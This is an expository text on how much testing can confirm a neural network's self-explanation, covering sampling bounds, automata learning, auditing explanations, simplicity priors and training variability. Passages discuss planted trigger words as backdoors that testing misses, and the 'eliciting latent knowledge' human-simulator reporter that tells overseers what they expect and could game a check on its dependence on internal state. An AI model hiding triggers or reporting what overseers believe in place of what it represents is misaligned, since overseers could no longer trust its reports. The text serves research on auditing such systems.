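A network that makes occasional errors won't have a perfect score even if it follows the stated rule. The tester then has to estimate how often the network and the rule disagree, which takes far more probes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, ln(2/*d*) / (2Δ²) probes are enough to estimate this rate to within Δ, with at most a probability *d* of a larger error. With *d* = 0.05, a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,000 probes, and a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million.

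### Choosing among many rules

The figure of 3,000 applies to a rule that the tester fixed before running the probes. A tester who starts with many candidates and keeps whichever one passes needs more, because every wrong candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. If there are *N* candidates and each wrong one disagrees with the network on at least a share *e* of inputs, the probability that any wrong one survives is at most *N*(1 − *e*)^*n*. Keeping this below *d* takes about

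*n* = (ln *N* + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*

For a million candidates, this is (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.001, or about 16,800 probes. A trillion candidates need only about 30,600, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of candidates. About 333,000 probes would be enough even if the candidates were all the strings of up to 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Those strings include every rule that anyone could state that briefly in those characters.

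The formula is useless if every possible mapping counts as a candidate. For all mappings over the 10¹⁵ five-word texts, it gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ probes, 700 times the number of texts.

A language model might also revise its self-explanation each time a probe refutes it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analyses a similar learner that tests each new hypothesis on fresh random examples. To keep the total risk below *d*, we can allow a risk of *d*/2 for the first hypothesis, *d*/4 for the second, and so on. With *e* and *d* as before, the first hypothesis needs about 3,700 probes and the tenth about 9,900. A hypothesis that passes is "probably approximately correct", a standard that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

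An approximately correct rule can be wrong about the input that matters most. Suppose a network outputs "True" for only one of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits, a password. The rule "always output False" matches the network on every other string, so it would pass 3,000 random probes 99.7% of the time.

### Inputs the source never produces

These bounds cover only disagreement on inputs from the same source as the probes. The two lizard rules never disagree on ordinary English text, so a tester who draws probes from it will miss the difference however many they draw.

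The source of the probes matters more here than their number. When the rules disagree on one text in 200, as with the 1,000-word vocabulary that included "zyrpluk", 600 random probes are enough. If the word appears in only one text in a billion, the tester needs 3 billion probes.

A guarantee for one source of inputs can carry over to another if the two are similar enough. If no input is more than *c* times as common in use as it was in testing, the disagreement in use is at most *c* × *e*. For example, a hospital where no kind of patient is more than five times as common as in the test could expect the stated rule to fail on at most 0.5% of its patients, instead of 0.1%. But no value of *c* covers an input that appears in use and never appeared in testing. An attacker who plants a trigger word during training and types it later introduces such an input.

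### Chosen probes

Testers who choose their probes sometimes need far fewer. A tester who knows that one of *N* candidate rules is right needs at least log₂ *N* yes-or-no probes in the worst case to identify it, because *k* answers can come out in at most 2^*k* ways. For a million candidates, that minimum is 20 probes.

Twenty probes suffice only if each one splits the remaining candidates roughly in half, and the domain may not contain such probes. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, each of the form "contains the word *w*" for a different word. If texts can be 500 words long, the tester can include half the remaining candidate words in each text and needs only ten probes. If texts can have only five words, each answer of "False" eliminates at most five candidates, so the tester may need about 200 probes.

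The worst case is a list that contains the stated rule and, for every input in the domain, a rival that differs from it only on that input. Each probe whose result matches the stated rule eliminates only one rival. For the five-word texts, log₂ *N* is about 50, but confirming the stated rule takes all 10¹⁵ probes, which would take 32 years at a million probes per second.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a measure that explains the contrast. The *teaching dimension* of a list of rules is the number of labelled examples that a teacher who knows the right rule needs to eliminate every other candidate, for the hardest rule on the list. For the list of single exceptions, it is *N* − 1, the largest value possible, because showing that a rule has no exception means ruling out each possible exception separately. If we remove the rule with no exception from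 the list, the teaching dimension falls to 1, because showing the exceptional input is enough to identify any of the other rules.

Goldman and Kearns also show that a tester who has to discover the rule needs at least as many probes as the teaching dimension. Someone checking a self-explanation is in a better position, much like the teacher's, because the model has already named the rule to confirm. For example, suppose a network's answer depends only on which of five words a text contains, and the model states the rule "contains lizard and rock but not gecko". Their method for rules of this form gives five probes:

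| Words in the text | Output under the stated rule |
|---|---|
| lizard, rock | True |
| lizard, rock, river, night | True |
| lizard, rock, gecko | False |
| rock | False |
| lizard | False |

If the network gives these outputs, the five probes eliminate every other rule that only requires some words and forbids others, although there are 32 combinations of words to test. The first two texts show that "river" and "night" make no difference to such a rule. Each of the other three differs from the first by one word, so together they show that all three conditions are necessary.

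The number of probes saved grows quickly with the number of words. With 20 words, a tester who has the correct rule needs at most 21 probes to confirm it. Without a stated rule, the tester may need 1,048,575, by a lower bound that Angluin proved, because the rule might specify all 20 words. In that case only one combination gives "True", and each "False" eliminates only one possibility. A correct self-explanation can therefore greatly reduce the number of probes needed, even if the tester doesn't trust it and only uses it to choose probes.

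But these figures depend on the assumed form of the rule. A network that also answers "True" to any text containing "zyrpluk" would pass all five probes in the table.

Finding the smallest set of probes for an arbitrary list of rivals can also be hard. Goldman and Kearns show that this is equivalent to a well-known hard problem, choosing the fewest sets that together cover a collection of objects. Repeatedly picking the probe that eliminates the most remaining rivals is fast and comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum number of probes.

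### Moore's theorem

Many rules apply to inputs of any length, so no finite number of probes can cover every possible input. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines that read one symbol at a time, move between a finite number of internal states and give an output that depends on the state. An experimenter can choose the symbols and read the outputs but cannot see the state.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can distinguish a finite-state machine from every machine that behaves differently. If the longest string in the experiment has 1,000 symbols, we can build a second machine that copies the first but counts symbols and reverses its output after the 1,000th. The experiment gives the same results on both. Similarly, texts of up to 1,000 letters cannot distinguish the rule "contains lizard" from a rule that gives the same answers on those texts and the opposite answers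 on longer ones.

The second machine needs extra states for counting, so a limit on the number of states makes a finite test possible. If the stated rule needs *m* states and the network has at most *n*, any difference between them shows up on some string of at most *m* + *n* − 2 symbols. For example, "the string has an even number of 1s" needs two states. If a network reads 0s and 1s and has at most four states, checking the 31 strings of up to four symbols settles whether it follows this rule. The tester must be able to restart the network before each string.

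A finite test can still be impractical. Yannakakis (2006), in a talk on testing such machines, gives Moore's example of a combination lock that opens only after the right sequence of symbols. With *n* states and *k* possible symbols, a tester may have to try all *k*^(*n* − 1) combinations. A detector for "zyrpluk" is such a lock with eight states, so a tester may have to try 26⁷, or about 8 billion, combinations.

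Real networks have a limited number of states because computers store numbers with finite precision. But a network that carries forward 100 numbers of 32 bits each can have up to 2³²⁰⁰ states, so this limit is far too large to help decide how many probes are enough.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that identifies a finite-state machine exactly, using a teacher who answers two kinds of query. A *membership query* is a request for the output on one input, so it is the same as a probe. An *equivalence query* is a request to check a complete hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the machine give different outputs.

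We can follow L* on a small relative of the lizard rule, "contains *ab*", for strings of the letters *a* and *b*:

1. L* asks about the empty string, *a* and *b*. All three answers are "False", so it proposes a machine with one state that always outputs "False".
2. The teacher rejects this and returns the counterexample *ab*, for which the right output is "True".
3. The counterexample shows that adding *b* to the end of a string can reveal a hidden difference. L* therefore asks about each string both alone and with *b* added.
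4. The answers now fall into three patterns, which L* treats as three states. It works out how each letter moves the machine between them and proposes the result, which the teacher accepts.

| String so far | Output | Output with *b* added | What the state records |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | False | False | no progress towards *ab* |
| *a* | False | True | the last letter was *a* |
| *ab* | True | True | *ab* has occurred |

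The whole process takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. In general, learning a machine with *m* states takes at most *m* equivalence queries, and the number of membership queries grows only polynomially with *m* and the length of the longest counterexample.

L* avoids the problem of the combination lock only because the teacher supplies counterexamples. For a network that answers "True" only to "zyrpluk", the first hypothesis would be "always False", and the teacher would have to supply the one string that refutes it. If the teacher can only run random probes, the guarantee is again only approximate.

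### L* on recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used trained networks as the teacher. A recurrent network updates its state, a list of numbers, after each symbol. It can answer membership queries directly, but not equivalence queries. The researchers approximated equivalence queries with a simplified copy of the network, made by dividing the network's possible states into regions and treating each as a single state.

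They then compared the simplified copy with the hypothesis from L* and, whenever the two disagreed about a string, ran that string on the real network. If the hypothesis was wrong, they had a counterexample. If the copy was wrong, they split one of its regions and continued. When no disagreements remained, they accepted the hypothesis.

Every counterexample from this method is genuine, because the network has classified it. But a hypothesis that the method accepts may still be wrong about the network, since the copy and the hypothesis can share a mistake. In 54 tests on networks trained on randomly generated rules, the method recovered the exact training rule 36 times. Once it accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

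One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which has an @ sign. It took less than four seconds to find each of these, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

By the random-probe formula, a perfect score on 2,000 test strings rules out an error rate above about 0.15% at the 95% level, but only for strings produced in the same way as the test set. Half of the test strings were generated addresses, and half were altered versions of such addresses. "25.net" could be rare or absent among strings produced this way and still be an obvious thing for a user to type.

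A second network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses from about 44,600 examples. Random sampling produced two counterexamples to the hypotheses from L* in 400 seconds. The guided search produced ten, most of which led L* to add one more level of nesting to its hypothesis. The ninth was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

Weiss and colleagues also cite a network by Gorman and Sproat that made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but occasional errors on a later set of 240,000. By the formula, even one error on the later set would be unlikely if both sets came from the same source and the developers had not used the validation set to choose the network. At least one of those conditions probably did not hold.

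L* handles noise badly and becomes slow when the network's behaviour is complicated. For the email network, after 178 seconds it had reached a hypothesis with 134 states that was barely better than chance on the training strings. The researchers suspect that no small machine describes the network. If so, any short statement of the network's rule would be wrong for some inputs, although L* could still refute particular statements without finding a correct one.

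### Auditing explanations of single decisions

The rules discussed so far cover the whole domain, but explanations often cover much less. A bank might tell an applicant, "We approve people with an income above 30,000 and no missed payments." In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) treat such an explanation as a region of similar inputs and a simple rule for that region. They ask how much data an outside auditor needs to estimate how often the explanations are badly wrong within their regions.

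Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation, but cannot choose the cases or inspect the model. The number of cases needed depends on *locality*, the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region an explanation covers. If that share is λ, the auditor needs roughly 1/λ cases, multiplied by factors that depend on the required accuracy. Only cases inside a region can test its explanation, and if a region holds one case in a million, the sample will usually contain no case from it except the one being explained.

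The lower bound is a worst-case result. Any auditing method with too little data will, for some model and set of explanations, give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. The proof assumes that the regions are small and that the data distribution lacks certain concentrations. A continuously varying feature, such as weight, is enough to ensure the second condition. A matching upper bound shows that auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

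The region a local explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the other two. Each explanation draws a flat boundary inside a ball around a point on the outer sphere. With *k* features, any such explanation is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − *k*) of the data, which is less than one case in a billion when there are 20 features.

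They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never be sure of its explanations in such settings. This is right for auditors who have to take cases as they come. But if an auditor can submit invented cases from inside the region, 30 random probes there would usually expose an explanation that fails on 10% of the region. The hard part is then inventing cases in realistic proportions. Most tests of language models' explanations use invented cases, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them directly.

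### When explanations reduce the number of queries

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study whether explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Their auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as an applicant's sex. The basic method is to draw random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If a share *e* of pairs get different outputs, detecting the sensitivity takes about ln(1/*d*) / *e* pairs, as before.

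A single query is enough if the model is a linear classifier and each answer comes with a counterfactual explanation, meaning the closest input that would get a different output. Suppose a model approves an application when 3*a* + 4*b* is at least 25 and ignores a third feature, *c*. For the input (0, 0, 0), the closest approved input is (3, 4, 0). The closest approved input always differs from the original in every feature that has a non-zero weight, so *c*, which stays at 0, has no effect on the output for any input.

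Other explanations help less. An *anchor* is a box around the input within which the output stays the same. In the worst case, anchors save nothing over learning the classifier without explanations, although in experiments with typical anchors the savings were large. For a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of simple tests, the explanation is the path that the input took. The worst-case number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages were much lower:

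| Data and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, depth 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Forest cover, depth 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, depth 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings are possible only if the auditor knows what type of model it is and the answers and explanations are truthful. If the explanations might be false, the auditor has to check them, and Yadav and colleagues calculate that checking anchors can take more queries than ignoring the anchors and testing at random. The one-query result assumes that the explanation is true, so it can't help the auditor decide whether a self-explanation is true.

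They also require the property to be *testable*, meaning that any two models that give the same output on every input must both have it or both lack it. Sensitivity to a feature is testable in this sense, but which version of XOR a network uses is not, because all versions give the same outputs.

### Proving two networks equivalent

Instead of probing, one can write the stated rule as a program, turn the program into a second network, and prove from the weights that the two networks always agree. A proof can cover a huge domain at once, as a few lines of algebra did for the two versions of XOR. But Weiss and colleagues describe the general problem for recurrent networks and finite-state machines as "likely to be intractable".

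For networks with a fixed number of inputs, there is unlikely to be a fast method that always decides whether two networks are equivalent. We can turn any logical formula into a network by using a few units for each AND, OR and NOT. Deciding whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 also decides whether any combination of inputs makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard problem in computer science. A method that quickly decided equivalence for every pair of networks would also solve satisfiability quickly, and so prove that P = NP. Testing every combination would take about 10³⁰ runs for a formula with 100 variables.

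Recurrent networks with exact arithmetic and no limit on input length are even harder to check. They can imitate any computer program, so we could build one that outputs 1 only if a given program has stopped by the time the network has read its input. Deciding whether this network always outputs 0 means deciding whether the program runs forever, which no algorithm can do for every program. Networks on real computers have finite precision, so this result doesn't apply to them, but an exhaustive search can still be far too large to complete.

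These results concern the hardest cases. A particular network may have a simple structure that makes a proof easy. No proof is needed when the domain is small enough to test every input, as it is for Zhong and colleagues' addition networks.

### Assumptions that make a finite number sufficient

The number of probes that is enough depends on what the tester can assume before starting.

| Assumption | Claim that the probes can support | Probes needed |
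|---|---|---|
| Later inputs come from the same source as the probes, and the rule may fail on 0.1% of them | The stated rule is approximately right | about 3,000 for 95% confidence |
| The network's rule is on a list of *N* candidates that differ within the domain | The rule is exactly right | at least log₂ *N* to find an unknown rule in the worst case, and at most *N* − 1 |
| The network has at most *n* states and the stated rule needs *m* | The rule is exactly right for inputs of any length | every string of up to *m* + *n* − 2 symbols |
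| The domain is finite and small | The rule is exactly right | every input |

The last three rows also assume that the network doesn't slip. In the first row, occasional slips count towards the 0.1%, but if any probe produces a mismatch, the tester needs more than 3,000 probes.

The first assumption is the easiest to defend, because a tester can sample from the inputs that people actually send and repeat the test when those inputs change. It supports only a limited claim, and it is unsafe to rely on where an attacker can choose the input. A list of candidates would support a much stronger claim, but a tester who has only seen outputs has no grounds for leaving the rule "contains lizard or zyrpluk" off the list. Those grounds would have to come from the network's weights, or from knowing how it was trained and which rules such training tends to produce.

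## Whether simplicity, training history or later learning can break ties

Most people would reject the candidate rule "contains lizard or zyrpluk" because "contains lizard" explains the same outputs more simply. They would be applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) recounts that Ray Solomonoff gave this principle a mathematical form in 1964.

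### A prior that halves with each extra bit

The *description length* of a rule is the number of bits (binary digits) in its shortest statement in some fixed language. In the simplest version of Solomonoff's idea, a rule of length *L* has a prior probability (its probability before any testing) proportional to 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves it. Some such decline is unavoidable because there are infinitely many rules and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

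Suppose each character takes five bits, which is enough for 26 letters, a space, an end mark and four spare symbols. "Contains lizard" has 15 characters and an end mark, so it takes 16 × 5 = 80 bits. "Contains lizard or zyrpluk" takes 27 × 5 = 135 bits. The prior therefore favours the lizard rule by 2⁵⁵ to 1, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1, and probes in ordinary English don't change these odds.

The prior also gives little total weight to the infinitely many rivals made from other invented words. A rival with a word of *k* letters needs *k* + 4 extra characters, and there are 26^*k* such words. Together, all these rivals have (1/32⁴) × (26/32 + (26/32)² + …), or about 1/240,000, of the lizard rule's prior.

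A few well-chosen probes can still outweigh a strong prior. If the network errs on 5% of inputs, each "True" for a text that contains only "zyrpluk" favours the rival by 19 to 1. Thirteen such answers outweigh the prior's 55 bits, provided the errors are independent.

However, the shortest surviving rule may be one nobody would state. If "contains" can match part of a word, "contains lizar" agrees with "contains lizard" on ordinary English and is five bits shorter, so its prior probability is 32 times as high.

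The ranking also depends on the language in which the rules are stated. A language could have two unusual basic words, "blix" for texts that contain "lizard" or "zyrpluk", and "drax" for texts that contain "zyrpluk" but not "lizard". In that language, the lizard rule becomes "blix and not drax".

| Language | "contains lizard" | "contains lizard or zyrpluk" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 bits | 135 bits | 2⁵⁵ to 1 for the lizard rule |
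| With "blix" and "drax" | 70 bits | 25 bits | 2⁴⁵ to 1 for the rival |

This is Goodman's "grue" problem, with simplicity measured in bits. Translating rules from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program, so the choice of language matters little for very long rules. For short rules, the translation program can be longer than the difference in length between the rules. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* calls this dependence on language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, since someone could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data.

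Description length also doesn't reflect whether someone had a motive to plant a rule. An auditor who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone planted a trigger word should put the odds against a rival rule that responds to one at about 1,000 to 1, however many bits it takes to write that rule down.

### What the theorems about simplicity cover

Statistical learning theory shows that if a learner chooses from a class of rules too limited to fit just any data, a rule that does well on a large random sample will probably do well on new inputs from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theorems support this claim about the whole class, not the common claim that simple rules are more likely to hold on new inputs.

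The formula for choosing among *N* candidates works equally well for a list of short rules and a list of long, convoluted ones, if the lists are the same size and fixed in advance. It therefore gives no reason to prefer the shorter of two surviving rules.

Large networks can compute so many different functions that the classical guarantees about performance on new data become useless, yet they often do well on new data after fitting their training data perfectly. One popular explanation is that training picks out the simplest function that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single function to success on new data, so the explanation relies on an unstated assumption.

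Their objection is weaker against using simplicity to judge self-explanations. An auditor wants to know which function the network computes, whether or not that function is good. Simplicity can break the tie if training tends to produce simple functions, and researchers can study directly whether it does.

### Whether networks favour simple functions

A small calculation shows how such a tendency could arise. A single unit with binary inputs *a* and *b* outputs 1 if *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ each be −1, 0 or 1, and let *c* be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Of the 36 possible settings, 24 make the unit give the same output for every input. Twelve other functions, such as "*a* OR *b*", have one setting each, and XOR has none. Choosing a setting at random would therefore give one of the two simplest functions, always 0 or always 1, two-thirds of the time.

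*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) cites several papers that report a similar bias in deep networks, including *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2019). Training may strengthen this bias. Developers often penalise large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that this already acts as a strong prior for functions with short programs. The paper also cites a related proof by Jacot (2025) that links the size of a logic circuit to the overall size of a network's weights. Arguments about the smallest possible weights apply less directly to a real network, because training may end with weights much larger than the minimum.

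A bias towards simple functions can also favour a different rule from the one people have in mind. Another paper cited in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* found that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are biased towards texture. Although "it has the shape of a cat" is a short explanation in English, a network may learn "it has the texture of fur" more easily. A simplicity prior for networks should therefore use a language in which the short rules are the ones that training easily produces, but length is much harder to measure in that language than in English.

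### Programs that fit every example

Sparsity did not single out one explanation, even for tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more node.

In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rule fits every example and is still wrong. They used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to recolour every plus-shaped yellow cluster light blue. The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote rules as programs, and in some runs an evolutionary search then altered and recombined the programs.

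For 106 of the 120 puzzles, this produced a program that reproduced every example. But the best program-writing method solved only 68, so for at least 38 of the 106, a program that fitted the examples failed to generalise. Stopping at the first program that fitted, instead of waiting for two that gave different answers, lowered the average score from about 66 puzzles to 56.

The same model solved 93 puzzles when it gave the answer grid directly, without a program. For 27 of the 28 puzzles that only this method solved, the model or the search had found a program that fitted all the examples. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the examples do not determine the rule and that people's shared sense of what is natural identifies the intended one.

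The researchers ranked programs by how many examples each program reproduced, not by length, so the study does not show that choosing the shortest program would have failed. They trained a classifier to choose among candidate programs, but it changed the evolutionary method's score by less than the usual variation between runs. Each puzzle has only a few examples, so the failure rate would not apply to a rule that has passed thousands of varied probes.

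### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

An auditor can also use a network's training history to judge which rule it implements, but a network trained on examples that follow a known rule may not have learned that rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether the same training produces the same behaviour. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run used the same pre-trained BERT and the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied.

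All 100 networks did about equally well on the standard test, and on average two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of its examples. McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic test with pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence doesn't imply the second, but a network that outputs "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second will get this pair wrong.

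| Test | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped, as above | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many weight settings that fit the data equally well, so which one it reaches depends on chance. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the networks that were relatively successful at using sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins (regions of low error among the possible weight settings).

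These results show that the rule cannot be inferred directly from the training data. Someone who knew the data, the architecture and the starting weights of BERT itself could not have predicted whether a particular run would get sentences with swapped subjects and objects right 0% or 66% of the time. Training history is informative where the runs agree, as they did on passive sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that more varied training data might make the runs agree more often.

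Training repeatedly can also provide a measured prior instead of an assumed one. If 30 of 100 runs follow some rule, the odds that another run will follow it are about 3 to 7. But sorting the runs requires a probe that distinguishes the rules, and a tester who has such a probe can use it directly on the network in question. Retraining is more useful for discovering which rival rules to test for, although it is very expensive for a large model.

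### Learning speed

How a network learns new tasks may tell us more about which rule it implements than its training history does. In the two XOR networks, the tasks that the final unit could learn depended on the middle values. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, uses a related idea to define implementation. On this definition, a network implements an algorithm in virtue of how quickly it learns other tasks.

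Suppose a network computes 2*x* + 2. It might double the input and then add 2, or it might add 1 and then double the result, which is 2(*x* + 1). Both algorithms give the same output for every *x*, but they need different changes to compute other functions.

| New mapping | Starting from 2*x* + 2 | Starting from 2(*x* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4*x* + 2 | change one number | change two, to get 4(*x* + ½) |
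| 4*x* + 4 | change two numbers | change one, to get 4(*x* + 1) |

Under this definition, a network that learns 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4 may implement the first algorithm, and one that learns 4*x* + 4 faster may implement the second.

In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters compared how quickly 100 small networks learned new mappings, using six pairs of mappings. They assigned an algorithm to a network if at least five pairs favoured the same one. They assigned 2*x* + 2 to 13 networks and 2(*x* + 1) to 54, and left 33 unassigned. Coin flips would have assigned an algorithm to about 22. The networks' accuracy and standard comparisons of their activations and weights did not reliably predict the assignments, so learning speed provided information that the other methods did not.

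It is less clear that learning speed measured the algorithm. If *f*(*x*) = 2*x* + 2, doubling the weights and the constant in the last layer gives 2*f*(*x*) = 4*x* + 4. Doubling the first layer's weights gives *f*(2*x*) = 4*x* + 2, provided the network still works for inputs twice as large. Every network in the study could use either shortcut, whatever its intermediate steps. Learning speed may therefore partly measure whether the first or last layer changes faster.

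Morrison and colleagues built a network by hand that computes 2*x* + 2 by doubling first, as an inspection of its parts shows. With ordinary training, it learned mappings like 4*x* + 2 faster, as expected. When the training procedure also pushed the weights to be similar to each other, it learned mappings like 4*x* + 4 faster. By the learning criterion, then, the same network with the same weights implements a different algorithm depending on how someone would train it next. Morrison accepts this consequence and argues that it is less objectionable than it seems. On the mechanistic view, it is a decisive objection to the learning criterion, because the network's present steps are identical in both cases.

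### Inductive bias probes and planetary orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network learns from a small amount of new data, rather than how fast it learns. A few examples leave most outputs undetermined, so the outputs the network then produces reveal its *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some functions over others. The paper calls this whole procedure, rather than a single test input, an *inductive bias probe*.

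In one of their simpler tasks, a marker moves left or right along a line, so the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" leave it in the same position. The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences, and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network's inductive bias follows position, it should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different places.

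The main experiment used a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them.

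The force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had piecemeal rules of thumb instead of a single law. But the program returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple one, so the five formulas are better evidence that the transformer doesn't use Newton's law than that it uses any particular alternative.

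A network that fails a test for Newton's law may still have learned another coherent rule. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a simplified version of the orbit task and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 past positions, a linear diagnostic classifier could recover the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal states almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With two, it recovered the force more accurately than the shape.

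The network with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately, so the more accurate network was not the more Newtonian one. A diagnostic classifier cannot show that a network uses the information it stores. Still, the experiment suggests that one design choice can change how a network predicts the same orbits. This is another reason not to infer a network's algorithm from its training data alone.

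### When learning changes what it measures

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a tester who fine-tunes a network ends up examining a different one. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Vafa and colleagues, and instead freeze the network's weights and fit a linear diagnostic classifier to its internal states. In simulations of fluids and orbits, the values they recovered correlated with the true physical quantities at above 0.90 in some cases, whereas methods that retrained the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

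In a repeat of the orbit experiment, the later layers lost information about speed and distance during fine-tuning and came to rely on constants such as mass. This fits the odd formulas in the original study, three of which omit distance. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulated supernova, the original network had failed to learn the physics, but the fine-tuned one scored well, presumably because it learned during the test.

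*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) gives a reason to expect such mismatches. Even when a network's internal states are well organised, fine-tuning can bypass them and store new information elsewhere. Failure to learn a related task is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the structure the task requires. Training a classifier on the frozen network can mislead in the opposite direction, because the classifier may find structure that the network does not use.

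Vafa and colleagues can answer that they set out to study the pre-trained network as a learning algorithm. People use such networks by adapting them to new tasks, so the changes that fine-tuning makes are part of what the researchers want to measure. A hospital that plans to retrain a model on its own patients' data has good reason to run their test. But if the hospital wants to know whether the model's explanation of yesterday's diagnosis was correct, it needs evidence about the weights that produced that diagnosis.

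## Whether a model's account of itself draws on the process it describes

When a hospital asks a model to explain a diagnosis, the network computes the explanation after it has given the diagnosis. It might compute the explanation from the internal states that led to the diagnosis, or only from the patient's notes and the diagnosis itself, from which any well-read outsider could suggest a reason. Either method can produce a correct explanation, so a correct explanation doesn't show which one the network used.

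### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, receives a camera feed and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans end with the diamond gone and the camera altered so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

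Two very different reporters would pass this training. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the room into human terms, while the *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | diamond | Yes | Yes |
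| open theft | no diamond | No | No |
| theft hidden by tampering | diamond | No | Yes |

The training data cannot include correct labels for the last row, because people can't tell that anything is wrong. On the other rows the two reporters have the same error, so the data don't favour either. If the people who write the labels sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistakes. As with the two lizard rules, a probe would separate the reporters, but here nobody can check the answer.

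Developers might try to exclude the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. If asked where an unseen guard is standing, it could use an unrelated internal value to choose among the positions consistent with the video. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without conveying anything the predictor represents about the guard.

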